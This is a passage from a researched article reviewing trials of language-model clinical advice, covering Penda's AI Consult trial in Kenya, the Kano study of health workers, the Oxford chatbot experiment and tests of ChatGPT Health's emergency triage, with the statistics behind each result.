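The overall failure rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients came from the high-risk clinic. The odds ratio for the combined figures is (84 ÷ 3,916) ÷ (80 ÷ 3,920), or 1.05, which makes the tool look slightly harmful. Within the high-risk clinic it is (75 ÷ 2,425) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,440), or 0.74, and within the low-risk clinic it is 0.75. A fair comparison compares patients at the same clinic, so the overall odds ratio should be about 0.75.

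Agweyu and colleagues did this for all the clinics and officers at once with a statistical model of the form:

log(odds of failure) = baseline + b × (1 with AI, 0 without) + clinic's own level + officer's own level

The adjusted odds ratio is e to the power b. In the trial, the raw odds ratio was 1.08 and the adjusted one 0.77.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it comes from the trial's main analysis, so the researchers did not add it to improve a disappointing result. But it deserves some caution, because the adjustment changes the result from slight harm to a sizeable benefit and there were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. Balancing the arms within each clinic, as Penda had done in its own rollout, would probably have left less to adjust for.

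### Better plans, but the same prescriptions

The trial confirmed that officers with AI Consult keep better records. The family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 70% higher with the tool. These gains are too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers also counted what officers did about a few specific conditions, and here the tool made no clear difference.

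| Measure | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high fever who got antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Patients with a high fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct | 42% | 46% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Newly diagnosed adults who started treatment for it | 17% | 24% |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test | 5.1% | 5.8% |
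| Young children assessed for malnutrition who got the diagnosis | 38% | 36% |

Only 315 patients had a high fever, so the study could have missed a moderate change in antibiotic use. The blood pressure result is stronger evidence because it comes from almost 5,600 adults. The diabetes result is also informative, since about 19 in 20 patients whose records marked them as at risk were not tested in both arms. The better ratings may reflect improvements in care for other conditions, or partly better note-taking.

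Patients spent slightly less on antibiotics, with an adjusted difference of 15 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. If the saving is real, it more than covers the model's 4-cent fee, though not necessarily the computers, software and staff the model needs. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so studies elsewhere need to confirm the finding.

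The doctors also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42, or about 4%, as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of an earlier version of the tool at the same clinics, found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits.) Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

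Officers failed to follow more than 700 good alerts in full, even if every alert they did follow in full was good. The trial tested the tool under everyday conditions, with no added incentives to use it.

### How many patients would a trial need?

Researchers usually want a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number needed is roughly:

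patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients in each arm. A cluster-randomised trial needs more patients, because those of the same officer tend to have similar results, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred patients of different officers. Agweyu and colleagues planned for this by multiplying the number by 1.5.

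| Fall to detect | Patients per arm | Patients per arm after allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |
| Death or admission from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and about 4,700 patients per arm were enough for that. But a halving was a lot to expect, because officers could ignore the tool's advice. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

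Only 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted, far too few to compare. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That number fits deaths and admissions better than treatment failure, since a trial of about 32,000 patients could detect a one-quarter fall in treatment failure. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and work involved.

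Studies of process measures need fewer patients. However, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the results easiest to attribute to a model tend to have less clinical meaning.

### No useful effect, or a small one?

A sceptic can read the trial as evidence that the tool does nothing useful for patients. The raw failure rates were almost the same, and officers prescribed and diagnosed much as before on the measures the researchers could count. There is also good reason to expect little benefit. In the 2025 study, doctors faulted more than half of the treatment plans that officers wrote without the tool, yet in the trial treatment failed in only 2% of patients whose officers worked without it. The two studies used different raters and standards, but the gap is so large that most of these errors can't have mattered much within two weeks. Alastair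 Denniston, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves.

The tool may instead have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

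Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in both arms worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they had learned. Some officers in the control arm had probably already used AI Consult, since the trial began four days after Penda's rollout ended and drew on much the same staff. Penda also audits its officers' work, which leaves less to improve than in a typical clinic. And two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or anaemia.

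The trial counted a return visit with the same symptoms as a treatment failure, which may have made good care look worse. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may be more likely to come back. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who got only suitable medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who got unsuitable ones.

A small benefit seems somewhat more likely than none, given the adjusted estimate and the better care plans. A large one is unlikely, because even the favourable end of the interval falls short of the halving the researchers had hoped for. If the tool does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees, which is cheap. But at most 31 of the 196 failures involved a death or a hospital admission, so most of the benefit would be sparing people a second visit. That is worthwhile in a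 city where patients lose a day's pay to see a clinician, but it is a much smaller benefit than the saved lives that advocates expect from AI.

### Newer models and later trials

The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. A better model could help, because GPT-4o missed many errors. In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the model's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% of those where it stayed red.

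A newer model would probably also have to give more persuasive explanations or raise fewer trivial alerts to win over officers who ignore sound advice. Njeri told NPR that she finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful. Penda also needed quick answers, and chose GPT-4o partly because models that reason at length took too long while the patient was waiting.

No later randomised trial of a language model advising health workers appears to have reported patient outcomes by early December 2026. The evidence is better for other kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes a trial of software that reads heart tracings and warns the doctor when a patient has a high risk of dying. Among 15,965 hospital patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors got the warnings, compared with 4.3% when they didn't. Most of the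 benefit was among patients whose tracings showed a high risk.

That trial had less than twice as many patients as the Kenyan one, but they were much sicker, and the software gave one warning about one danger. A language model might be easier to test, and do more good, with patients this sick than with people who mostly have coughs and fevers. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned trial that would give doctors a model's advice on 1,000 patients in intensive care, where deaths are common. The trial has not started recruiting, and its main outcome is a composite of medical errors.

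## Can care plans look better on paper without being better for the patient?

In the Kenyan trial, doctors who read the records preferred the care plans written with a model's help, but the trial couldn't establish that patients fared better. One possible reason is that a record doesn't show what the health worker overlooked, so a plan can look complete and consistent and still treat the wrong disease. Abaluck and colleagues studied this in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where a doctor examined every patient before judging the plans.

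The study took place in two private outpatient clinics owned by the same company, EHA Clinics. The health workers were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and normally work under a nurse or doctor. In understaffed public clinics, they are often the only health workers a patient sees.

### One patient, two plans and a doctor

One woman came in with pain in her right leg. The health worker recorded a high blood pressure of 163/107, suspected a joint problem and planned to give her the painkiller naproxen. The model's advice was to measure the pressure again, treat it if it stayed high, check the joint for swelling and redness, and reconsider naproxen, which can raise blood pressure.

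Every patient in the study went through the same steps:

1. The health worker questions and examines the patient and writes a plan. It can include conditional prescriptions, such as a malaria drug to give only if the test is positive.
2. The model comments on the plan. The health worker revises it or leaves it alone, and the software keeps both versions.
3. A doctor sees the patient, who repeats the whole story. The doctor writes a separate plan, orders tests and treats the patient.
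4. Research staff offer tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the doctor has already ordered them. The results arrive after the patient has gone home, so they can't influence the doctor's plan.
5. That evening or the next day, the doctor reads the results, updates his or her own plan and rates the health worker's two versions. They carry the labels A and B in random order, and the doctor must finish rating A before seeing B.

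The health workers did not tell patients what they thought was wrong, and nobody used the model's advice to treat anyone. This protected patients and also made the comparison more precise. If one group of patients had received assisted care and another unassisted care, one group might have been sicker. Here each patient has both plans, and the researchers could estimate:

rating of a plan = patient's own level + b × (1 if assisted, 0 if not) + c × (1 if rated first, 0 if second)

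The number b is the effect of the advice. Its standard error was 1.6 percentage points for the share of plans with an error. With two separate groups of 450 patients, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, so the groups would have needed to be roughly four times as large to match the precision of the paired design.

The doctors also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose under the health worker's plan compared with their own. To help them, the researchers built a scale with worked-out examples. A needless antibiotic costs a child about 5 hours, through the risk of diarrhoea. Untreated malaria costs a young child 11 weeks. For a child in septic shock who doesn't get the right antibiotic, the researchers started from a 12.2% risk of death, which rises about fivefold with the wrong drug, and 57 years of healthy life ahead:

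(5.05 × 12.2% − 12.2%) × 57.05 years ≈ 28 years

On this scale, one such mistake does as much harm as almost 50,000 needless antibiotics.

### The sample and the labelling error

The study covered 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May 2025, with 21 health workers and eight doctors. For nearly all of the first four weeks, a software fault labelled every unassisted plan A, so doctors always rated that plan first. Doctors were harsher on whichever plan they read first, and were 2.7 points more likely to find an error in it, so the fault would have made the model look better than it was.

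The researchers discarded the doctors' ratings from that period, which left 491 visits. The main analyses of the ratings include 450 of these. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a plan included a test that came back positive.

The trial's public registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), identifies the model as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) calls it GPT-4, but the registration gives the exact version. World Bank analysts reran the study's code and got the same results.

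### Health workers liked the advice and used it

After reading the model's comments, health workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits they reported that the advice had helped them provide better care. When they left the study, 17 of 19 said they trusted the advice.

Staff reported a medical error in the advice in only 0.5% of visits, but 10 of 18 said in the exit survey that the advice had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that this is because anyone who reported an error during a visit had to write an explanation. A clinic that relied on staff to flag bad advice would probably hear about very little of it.

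### Doctors who only read the notes

Three academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed the notes of 59 patients. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site doctor had seen serious harm in the unassisted plan or a large difference between the two plans. Two of the three academic doctors rated each patient's plans without knowing which plan was assisted. The table compares the two groups of raters on these patients.

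| Share of plans with | Academic doctors: without advice | Academic doctors: with advice | On-site doctors: without advice | On-site doctors: with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63.4% | 47.6% | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | 37.5% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | 11.7% | 47.1% | 40.6% |

All three improvements in the academic doctors' ratings are too large to put down to chance, but none of the improvements in the on-site doctors' ratings are. When asked which plan would do less harm, the academic doctors chose the assisted plan 25 percentage points more often than the unassisted one, while the on-site doctors chose it 7 points less often.

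This contrast is less certain than it looks because there were so few patients. The on-site doctors' estimate is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in treatment errors to a 6-point rise, and the two groups saw almost the same reduction in long-term harm (8.4 and 6.5 points). The higher error rates found by the on-site doctors mean little, since the researchers picked many of these patients because those doctors had rated their plans badly.

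The two groups often disagreed about individual patients. On short-term harm, an academic doctor and the on-site doctor agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. On long-term harm, their agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Why the two groups of doctors disagreed

The on-site doctors' greater knowledge of the patient can't fully explain the result, because the academic doctors had the on-site doctor's notes and all the test results. The academic doctors hadn't met the patient, but they were better informed than a reviewer who sees only the health worker's record, as in the Kenyan studies.

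When the researchers read the cases, the difference seemed to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, like the woman with the painful leg. The model's advice changed these patients' plans, and the academic doctors expected more benefit than the on-site doctors did. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risk better, or the on-site doctors may have doubted that a patient who came about a sore leg would keep taking pills for a condition she couldn't feel.

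The clinics' priorities probably mattered too. The model's standing instructions described high blood pressure as "a low priority" unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, but the model still put it first in the woman's case. A doctor who shared the clinics' view would give little credit for that advice, but an academic doctor might consider it the most valuable part of the visit. If the academic doctors were right, the assisted plans were better for these patients, and the on-site ratings understate the benefit.

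Better paperwork is another possible reason for high marks. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) points out that busy clinicians often record only the next step, and that seeing a full plan may prompt them to write down things they already intended to do. That would improve the record without changing the patient's care. In Kano, all 18 health workers who answered the question said the model had improved their record-keeping.

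Studies that judge only text can't separate these possibilities. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, another Nigerian study, reviewers preferred the answers that health workers wrote with ChatGPT's help and found them more trustworthy. The Kano results are a reason not to assume that such answers would leave patients better off.

### Doctors who had examined the patients

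The best evidence from Kano is the on-site doctors' ratings of all 450 patients, which don't depend on a hand-picked sample.

| On-site doctors' judgement | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Short-term harm | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | 18.8% |
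| Missing drug | 38.3% | 35.8% |
| Wrong or unnecessary drug | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Tests of little use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 |

The assisted plans had fewer missing drugs and missing instructions but more unhelpful tests, and only these three changes are statistically significant. The margin of error for the change in treatment errors runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 2, so the advice can't have fixed more than a small part of what the doctors found wrong. The doctors thought the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases, and in the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often.

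Before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) filed an analysis plan that named four main outcomes. Naming them in advance matters because the study has dozens of measures, and a few will change by chance.

| Main outcome | Without advice | Change with advice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 points | 1.6 |
| Severe loss of healthy time | 2.9% | −0.9 points | 0.5 |
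| Plan with the smaller loss of healthy time | 14.0% | +3.6 points | 2.6 |
| Wrong treatment for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia | 7.4% | −0.4 points | 0.4 |

All four changes favour the model, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The second is the most interesting because it concerns the most dangerous plans, but it amounts to about four patients out of 450, too few to rely on. If it were real, it could matter more than the other three combined, because the most severe errors on the researchers' scale shorten a patient's life by decades.

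Dislike of AI doesn't seem to have lowered the doctors' ratings of the assisted plans. The blinding was imperfect, since the doctors correctly guessed which plan was assisted 58% of the time. But they tended to give better ratings to the plan they believed was assisted, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the harm instead of the doctors. Its ratings were much stricter, with 96% of unassisted plans rated as causing short-term harm, but they also showed no clear difference between the two versions.

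### What the laboratory tests showed

Test results don't depend on a doctor's opinion of the plan. For each disease, the table shows the number of patients whose status the researchers could establish, including patients without relevant symptoms, whom they classed as healthy. The last three columns give the number of tests in each set of plans and, in brackets, how many of the positive cases those tests would have found.

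| Disease | Patients | Positive cases | Health workers without advice | Health workers with advice | On-site doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 575 | 15 | 313 (13) | 290 (12) | 138 (9) |
| Urinary infection | 354 | 15 | 27 (2) | 41 (3) | 14 (3) |
| Anaemia | 449 | 49 | 41 (4) | 65 (5) | 20 (4) |

Health workers wanted to test more than half of all patients for malaria, although it was the dry season and fewer than 3% had it. The model was instructed to recommend a malaria test only when nothing else explained the fever, and its advice led to 23 fewer tests. This was a small reduction, given that the doctors ordered fewer than half as many tests as the health workers.

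The assisted plans missed one malaria case that the unassisted plans caught, because of the health worker's edit rather than the model's advice. The advice was to confirm that the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

For anaemia, the model's advice led to 24 more tests, which found one more case. Testing 24 people at random from the same group would have found two or three, so the advice doesn't seem to have picked out the right patients, though a difference this small could be chance. For urinary infection, 14 more tests also found one more case. At about 50 cents a test, finding that infection cost $7, which may well be worth paying, so a rise in negative tests isn't in itself a sign of bad advice.

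The bigger problem is that 44 of the 49 people with anaemia would have gone home without a test even with the model's help. The on-site doctors missed 45.

Treatment for the three diseases didn't measurably improve either. Errors were fairly rare to begin with, partly because most health workers wrote that they would treat only after a positive test. Abaluck and colleagues suspect the health workers were more careful than usual. They knew researchers would check their plans, no patient was pressing them for a drug, and the clinic earned nothing from what they prescribed.

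### Good advice and bad advice nearly cancelled out

To find out why so many changes did so little good, the researchers had GPT-5 label each of the model's recommendations as helpful if it would bring the plan closer to the on-site doctor's, or unhelpful if it would take the plan further away. GPT-5 then compared the two versions of each plan to see which recommendations the health worker had followed.

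The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, even though it was told to be brief. Of these, 53% were helpful, 35% were unhelpful and the rest had no clear effect. The balance was worse for the decisions that matter most at the end of a visit. Drug recommendations were almost as likely to be unhelpful as helpful, and test recommendations were more often unhelpful than helpful.

| Subject | Helpful recommendations per 100 patients | Share followed | Unhelpful recommendations per 100 patients | Share followed |
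|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 49 | 52% | 43 | 35% |
| Tests | 37 | 48% | 49 | 45% |
| Care advice | 36 | 34% | 16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 73 | 24% | 22 | 23% |
| All | 198 | 37% | 132 | 34% |

The researchers concluded from the last row that health workers chose among the recommendations little better than chance. The workers followed 37% of the helpful ones and 34% of the unhelpful ones.

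The rows above it are more encouraging. Health workers followed about half of the helpful drug recommendations but only a third of the unhelpful ones. For care advice, such as what to do at home, they were three times as likely to follow a helpful recommendation as an unhelpful one. This doesn't show in the overall figures because so much of the helpful advice was about history and examination, and health workers seldom acted on that kind of advice, helpful or not. They could apparently tell good advice from bad about a drug they knew, but not about a test.

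Even so, the filter was too weak to make much difference. Per 100 patients, health workers made about 25 drug changes that brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 15 that took it further away. For tests, 18 changes brought the plan closer and 22 took it further away.

The model's advice also didn't address most of the differences between the health worker's plan and the doctor's. In slides with the same title as the registration, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) give a preliminary count of 3.7 differences per patient. The model made a relevant suggestion for fewer than one in ten of these, and health workers acted on it for about 3%. The later analysis counted helpful advice more generously, so the two sets of figures don't match. In both, most of the differences remained. About 65% of plans lacked a drug that the doctor prescribed, with or without advice.

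### What if the model had known more?

If the health worker never asked how long a fever had lasted, the model may accept a diagnosis that the answer would have ruled out. To test how much such gaps mattered, the researchers built an artificial record for each patient, which combined the on-site doctor's account of the symptoms and examination with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They then sent this record to the same model with the same instructions.

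The advice on tests improved, with helpful recommendations rising from 37 to 47 per 100 patients and unhelpful ones falling from 49 to 42. The advice on drugs hardly changed. Across all types of advice, the model still made about 125 unhelpful recommendations per 100 patients, down from 132.

Missing information therefore explains part of the failure, but apparently not most of it. The doctor's notes may have been incomplete too, since doctors also leave out what seems obvious to them. Or the model may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts, and the experiment can't show whether those conclusions were wrong. The doctors missed nearly every case of anaemia, so a recommendation to test for it could be medically sound and still count as unhelpful.

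The model used in Kano was small and is now more than two years old. A current one would probably draw better conclusions from the same notes. Anyone with access to the records could test this by running a new model on both versions. If its advice on drugs came much closer to the doctors', the old model's reasoning was the main problem. If it didn't, either the necessary facts were probably missing from both versions, or the model was applying a different standard of good treatment from the doctors'.

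A model can't supply facts that nobody has collected, but this one often recommended collecting them. The largest group of helpful recommendations concerned history and examination, and health workers followed fewer than a quarter of these. The tool also commented only once, so if a health worker went back, asked about the fever and changed the record, the advice stayed the same. Penda's AI Consult, by contrast, checks a record again after every change. This part of the process may be easier to improve than the model.

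Another option is to let the model question the patient directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE interview 100 patients by text chat before an appointment at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diseases included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated them about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians weren't working unaided, because they had received AMIE's interview and list of diseases. Patients had to speak English and own a computer, requirements that many patients in Kano could not meet. Still, good information wasn't enough to make AMIE's plans as practical as the clinicians', and impractical advice is an even bigger problem in a clinic with seven kinds of test and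 no scanner.

### How far do the results apply elsewhere?

Most of these results use the doctors' judgement as the standard, and the doctors were sometimes wrong. They had much more training than the health workers, and the academic reviewers found a serious error by the on-site doctor in only two of the 59 cases. But the doctors would have missed six of the 15 malaria cases, while the health workers without advice would have missed two. When a doctor was wrong, the researchers' method penalises correct advice. Test results avoid this problem, but only for three diseases.

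The patients were also harder cases than these health workers normally handle. The on-site doctors considered 24% of those in the main sample seriously ill, and in 77% of visits the health worker said that outside the study they would have referred the patient to a doctor. For those patients, the detailed plan might never have been carried out, and the most useful advice might have been to refer them sooner. The results are less informative about the simple cases that health workers treat on their own. They also don't cover emergencies, injuries or births, which the study excluded, according to FindATrial's *Using computer feedback to improve healthcare quality in Nigeria*.

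Sautmann and colleagues add that EHA's health workers are better trained than average and that the study did not cover the malaria season. The tool could therefore do more good elsewhere, since less trained staff make more mistakes and a missed malaria case matters more when malaria is common. But less trained staff might also be worse at rejecting bad advice.

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The results are a good reason not to spend public money on a tool like this one, but a much weaker reason to give up on AI support altogether, because the researchers tested one small model that commented once, in two clinics owned by the same company.

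The study also can't show how the advice would have affected patients' health, because every patient received the doctor's treatment. The nearest substitute is the doctors' estimate that patients would lose an average of about 42 days of healthy life under an unassisted plan, and about six fewer under an assisted one. A few very severe cases dominate that average, so the margin of error for the difference is huge, from 35 fewer days lost to 23 more.

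## What happens when people consult a model themselves?

Many people already ask a language model about their symptoms without involving a health worker. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a poll published in March in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases in use among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

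OpenAI has reported that about 40 million people a day seek health information from its products. This figure probably covers health questions to ChatGPT in general. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives it as the number using ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but Pye's *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (2026) reports that the tool went first to a small group of early users.

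Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves and understand laboratory results, and that nearly all who do so find the information helpful. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks. These patients also used models to prepare for appointments, negotiate decisions with their doctors and seek comfort.

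Finding an answer helpful is weak evidence that it was right, because most people can't check it. Checking may be hardest for those who need it most, such as people who struggle to get care. About one in five American users told KFF that trouble paying for care or getting it was a major reason they asked a chatbot, and NORC found that people without regular access to care trusted AI slightly more.

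### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence on whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do comes from a randomised experiment that the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the largest of its kind. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to imagine that they were the patient and answer two questions:

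- Which service do you need: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance?
- Which medical conditions led you to that choice?

Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or to join a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

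| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right service | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

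The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it did so no more than about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of service. Across all four groups, participants chose the right service 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The drop from 94.9%, the models' average when working alone, to less than 34.5% when people used them has received most of the attention, but part of it may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more would have had a better chance of including a correct one.

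The choice of service matters more to a patient. The models' accuracy on this choice fell much less in conversation because it was mediocre to begin with, at 56.3% when they worked alone. Even if every participant had told the model every fact and followed its advice exactly, nearly half would still have gone to the wrong place.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The second row of the table divides the loss into two parts. The models' average fell 26 points, from about 95% when they worked alone to 69% when they talked with a participant. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

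Missing information explains much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the model's answers were similarly limited.

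The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One gave a British user part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming case, the student with the headache had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent treatment of similar messages, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began, but GPT-4o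 did not.

The second fall happened after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A participant who copied everything the model mentioned would have scored about 69% on this question. The health workers in Kano had much the same difficulty, despite three years of training.

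Some participants did better, including one who noticed that the model had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation back to the right answer. But others relied on the model's tone. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The setting may have made the chatbots look worse than they would with real patients. Participants had to guess when asked about a symptom missing from the scenario, which a real patient could have reported. They also earned only £2.25 and had nothing at stake. But the setting may have helped the chatbots too, because participants could consult a clear description of the illness written by doctors, whereas real patients have to notice and describe their symptoms themselves. The control group could use the health service's website, which is an unusually good alternative, so a chatbot might compare better in a country with no such site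 in the local language.

### Has anyone repeated it with newer models?

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Current models would probably make fewer of the mistakes in the transcripts, but it is much less certain that people would give them the necessary facts or pick out the right suggestion. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the study with human participants and newer models.

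Recent tests mostly use a program in place of the patient. *ELICITED* (2026), for example, has models question a simulated patient and compares what they ask about. Several strong general models devoted a larger share of their questions to the details of each symptom before moving to other topics. This is encouraging because missing details caused many of the failures in Oxford.

However, simulated patients are poor substitutes for real people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, much better than the people had done. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to people's results for naming conditions, and only a weak one for choosing the service. Scores on medical exam questions predicted people's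 results no better. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic right, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

Adam Mahdi, the experiment's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing a service. Models themselves were still weak at triage after 2024. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 OpenAI models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model got 78% right, and newer models were not better overall. Taking the least urgent of a model's repeated answers raised accuracy by four points, which suggests that the models tended to send people to care they didn't need.

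### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, ran the first independent test of ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. They wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three doctors set the right level of urgency for each. The researchers tested each case in 16 variations, such as one with a friend who plays down the symptoms, for a total of 960 tests. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of its answers to clear emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites the study's finding that the tool also told people to seek care in 64.8% of its answers to cases suitable for home care.

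The 51.6% figure is much less reliable than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found from the released data that it rests on only four cases. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. In each pair, one version included measurements and the other only symptoms. Each case had 16 variations, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

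In the test, the tool also could not ask questions and had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. To find out how much these restrictions mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 cases to six models from early 2026 in four formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. The table shows how often the models recommended too little urgency in the four emergency cases.

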